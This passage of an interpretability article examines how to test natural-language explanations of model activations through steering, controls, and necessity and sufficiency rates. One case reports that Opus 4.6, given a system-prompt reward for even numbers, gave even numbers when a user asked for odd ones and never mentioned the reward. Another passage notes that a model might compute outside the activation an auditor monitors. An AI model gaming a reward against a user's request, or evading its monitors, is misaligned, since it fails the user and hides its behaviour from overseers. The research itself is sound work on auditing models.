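Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the carrot couplet by changing the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and steering only at the line break after "grab it". At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house", which appeared roughly equally often. The researchers put the success rate at about 50 percent. Fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended in either word because some of the output was partly incoherent. One line ended with "that of a mouse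 in a house of a cat".

They also tried a more precise edit, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the mouse explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained on the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

On Opus 4.6, replacing the activation should have removed whatever it held about a rabbit, but the model's behavior didn't change. The rabbit content at that layer and position was therefore probably not necessary for the rhyme, unless the rebuilt activation still contained traces of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

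Steering may have succeeded where replacement failed because it can exaggerate the edit. If the two reconstructions have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the difference between them is about 0.32 times that length. Steering at a strength of 0.5 then enlarges the difference by more than half.

In the second case, a system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the activation explanations, so the researchers edited them to state that even numbers were penalized.

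They steered at a single token, the closing bracket of the reward instruction, where the explanations showed the reward most clearly. They made each steering vector by averaging over five explanations of that token, and repeated this ten times with new explanations. These vectors raised the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did, and every response was still a number.

The reward edit replaced only "reward" with "penalty", yet it changed which numbers the model chose. In that respect, the result is more interesting than the couplet, where the edit contained the word "mouse" and might just have made that word more likely. However, small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, affected whether the model gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect on Anthropic's public service. When a model is so close to switching, many disturbances might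 return it to its usual odd numbers, so the comparison with random vectors is essential.

### Did the edit change old content or add new content?

A successful edit may have changed information the model was using, or it may have worked like an extra sentence in the prompt. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reward vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment shows that the activation can affect the choice of number, but not that the original activation was a belief about rewards. It could have been, for example, a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward a certain kind of output.

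To test whether the vector works only by reversing stored information about a reward, one could add the same vector while asking the model for a random even number, without mentioning rewards. If so, the model should still give even numbers, because there is no reward to reverse. If it starts giving odd ones, the vector adds information of its own.

For the couplet, it helps to count how often "rabbit" disappears separately from how often "mouse" appears. The loss of "rabbit" is relevant to the original claim, though any large enough disturbance might cause it. The appearance of "mouse" shows that the reconstructor can write a mouse into the activation, which might be possible even if the model had never planned to mention a rabbit. Changing "rabbit" to "animal" would be a cleaner test of the original claim because it removes the specific rhyme without suggesting another.

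An edit is also more convincing if it changes the model's answer about something the edit doesn't name. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. When shown a Canadian flag, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the country's capital as "Ottawa". The researchers edited its activations to replace Canada with Australia. Swapping only the parts tied to the two countries' names made the model call the country "Australia", but it still gave the capital as "Ottawa". Swapping a broader set of parts related to the countries changed its answer for the capital to "Canberra".

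When choosing those parts for the capital questions, Huang and Wang excluded the words for the capitals, so the edit was less likely to insert the answer directly. The result suggests that later layers used the edited country to work out the capital. Asking only for the country would not have revealed the difference between the two edits.

### Content that is stored but not used

This problem predates NLAs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest. The neurons responded to 64 percent of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the phrases the neurons responded to. For instance, a neuron described as responding to four-digit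 years responded to "1959" in one sentence but not to "2003" in another.

The original scores did not reflect such errors because each was calculated from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". Few random texts contain "2001", so the mistake would rarely show up.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used what the explanations described. If a neuron represents years, for example, then giving the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and setting the neuron to the value it takes for a different year should change the model's answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their explanations gave them. But a single neuron is a tiny part of a network, and they suspect that the important information is spread over many. The failure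 may therefore be due as much to testing single neurons as to flaws in the explanations.

Spreading the edit over more of the activation doesn't guarantee an effect, though. Munigety removed fifteen name features from GPT-2 small and found that none was necessary, although removing one lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. The more selectively a feature responded to one name, the less it tended to influence the output (correlation −0.56), so a very specific description can be a poor guide to a feature's influence.

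RECAP, which trains a model to keep chosen facts readable in its activations, is an even clearer case. Dingeto reports that replacing the activation that held these facts changed the model's behavior by only about 0.003. An explanation could therefore state the facts correctly, and its reconstruction could depend on them, even though the model barely used them at that point. Dingeto warns that a model might also perform its computation without using the part of the activation that an auditor monitors.

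Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict behavior. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behavior in a model's responses and edits the prompt to see what affects that behavior. In one case, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story stayed a comedy when CHIVE changed the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" to "I love being accepted".

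They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if it had changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had changed it by at most 15. Opus 4.8 predicted either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read activations. One was an NLA, which could explain up to 32 positions in each of five requests.

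None of the tools improved the predictions for either Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings overnight. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped.

This doesn't show that the models ignored what the explanations described. A capable predictor can get a lot of information from the transcript, which leaves less for an explanation to add. The same kinds of tools have also helped uncover behavior that researchers had trained into a model. However, the tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The NLA explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior, so its explanations seldom made the kind of claim that Šekrst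 and Geld consider explanatory.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with misleading hints. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell whether it had, using an NLA's explanation of the activation at the square. The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterward, and giving the NLA more layers and positions didn't help.

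They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. That is plausible, since an activation comes from a single run, and storing what would have happened without the square would not obviously help the model. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would not replace changing it and observing the result.

### Activations the model would never compute

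An edited activation can be out-of-distribution, just like a text with missing words. The later layers learned to process activations the earlier layers produce, and adding a vector may create a combination that never normally occurs. The output may then change because the activation is unusual rather than because of what the claim describes.

Under the formula, adding a vector at right angles to the activation with a strength of 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees and makes it 12 percent longer. This disturbance may have caused some of the odd lines about mice. A small edit may keep the activation normal but be too weak to affect the output.

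Huang and Wang compared ways of editing the parts related to a country. One method replaced them with the matching parts from a real run on another country's flag, and it remained reliable as they included more parts. Another removed the original parts and added an average direction for the new country at a chosen strength. Its success fell as the number of parts grew. It suppressed the old answer well but also made the new one less likely. The first method may have worked better because the model had computed the replacement values together, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

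Researchers often look for edit strengths that keep the output coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a strength of 0.1 in their experiments on suspicion of testing, which had generally kept the output coherent in an earlier audit. Coherence is a useful minimum, but a model may write fluent text in response to an abnormal activation, just as a classifier may be confident about a meaningless fragment. Checking the edited activations directly would be better. Researchers could adapt the familiarity test that Madsen and colleagues used on masked texts to check whether an edited activation leads to unusual values in later layers.

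Even a sound result may not hold for other prompts. Munigety tested the name features with new content words, new names and reworded prompts. The features' effects on the output became much weaker, including in cases where the features still responded as before. A claim can therefore still accurately describe when a feature is active but no longer be a good guide to what the feature does.

### Controls for a single claim

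Šekrst and Geld propose a test for a clause about what an activation does. If editing the clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the clause should count as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model's behavior matches the clause.

Experimenters need to record the size of each change before steering, because the formula rescales every difference to the same length. Suppose editing the rabbit in the explanation changes the reconstruction by 0.30 times an activation's length, and editing the white jacket changes it by 0.01. At a strength of 0.5, the formula multiplies the rabbit difference by about 1.7 and the jacket difference by 50. The jacket vector may then be mostly noise, but it will be applied at the same strength as the rabbit vector.

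A convincing test would include several controls:

| Control | Example for the couplet | Possibility it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Add a random vector of the same length | Any push of that size removes "rabbit" |
| Irrelevant edit | Change the white jacket to a blue coat, and scale the vector to the same length | Any edit to the explanation removes "rabbit" |
| Scrambled edit | Change "rabbit" to a different random noun in each of several explanations, and average the vectors | Removing "rabbit" has the effect, whatever replaces it |
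| Several strengths | Test 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and report all three | The effect appears at only one convenient setting |
| Fixed prediction | Write down in advance how much more often "mouse" or "house" should appear | The researcher counts any change as a success |

Random directions are not enough by themselves. In the strongest case from Eftekharizadeh's experiment with expert opinions, the tested direction beat a random one with similar geometry in all three runs, and only the control with scrambled labels exposed the problem. Eftekharizadeh therefore subtracts the effect of the control:

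specific effect = effect of the tested edit − effect of the control edit

Suppose the rabbit-to-mouse edit lowers the share of rabbit rhymes from 90 to 10 percent, and the jacket edit, scaled to the same length, lowers it from 90 to 40 percent. Then only 30 points of the 80-point drop are specific to the rabbit. If "mouse" appears in half the lines after the rabbit edit and never after the jacket edit, that 50-point difference is larger, but it is evidence about the mouse the edit added rather than the rabbit it removed.

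Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each edit changed the activation, because directions of equal length didn't always produce equal changes. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but its edits were unequal in size, which made the result hard to interpret. Without the check on edit size, the result would have looked like a clear success.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether copying five features from one sentence's activation into another's changes which verb the model prefers. A prompt counts as a success only if copying from the chosen sentence changes the verb and copying from a control sentence doesn't. The most successful kind of feature for GPT-2 succeeded on an average of 9 percent of prompts, with individual runs ranging from 3 to 18 percent. Random features never succeeded. The effect is small and varies between runs,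 but because of the control, a general disturbance is unlikely to explain it.

The layer and position must be chosen as strictly as the prediction. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one where the edit works may be reporting a chance success. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer using separate questions, without looking at the effects of the edits, and analyzed the final test questions only once. If an edit fails under these rules, the researcher can conclude only that the tested route is not established. The model might use the same information at another layer or in a form that the edit didn't reach.

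### Necessity and sufficiency for behavior

Huang and Wang show how to report such tests as rates. They asked for the capital of the country on a flag, and kept only cases where Qwen3-VL-8B was right with the flag and wrong with a plain gray image. For each case, they made two edits:

- Necessity: in the run with the flag, replace the parts related to the country with those from the gray run. The case passes if the answer becomes wrong.
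- Sufficiency: in the gray run, insert the parts related to the country from the run with the flag. The case passes if the answer becomes right.

Write *N* = 1 if a case passes the necessity test and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* in the same way for sufficiency. Over *n* cases:

- necessity rate = Σ *N* / *n*
- sufficiency rate = Σ *S* / *n*
- joint rate = Σ (*N* × *S*) / *n*

With the largest set of country-related parts, the inserted information recovered about 85 percent of the answers, but it was both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent. Other parts of the activations could apparently support the answer when the selected ones were missing. Reporting only the 85 percent figure would greatly overstate how much the model depended on the selected parts.

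The same design could work for a claim in an activation explanation. To test the claim that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", a researcher would need lines that reliably lead to that rhyme and similar lines that don't. "He saw a taxi and had to grab it" might lead to "habit" instead. To test necessity, the researcher would change "rabbit" to "animal" in the explanation of the carrot line, steer with the difference vector and count how often the "rabbit" rhyme disappears. To test sufficiency, they would add the reverse of that vector at the end of the taxi line and count how often "rabbit" appears. Each count would need the controls above and enough pairs of lines to give a meaningful rate.

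Even if the sufficiency rate is high, the vector might just suggest a rabbit rather than restore the model's own plan. The necessity rate tests this more directly, but it may be low even for a correct claim if the model has another way to produce the same rhyme. This could be a bigger problem in larger models. Huang and Wang repeated their tests on nine models from three families, and in every family the necessity rate fell as the models got larger.
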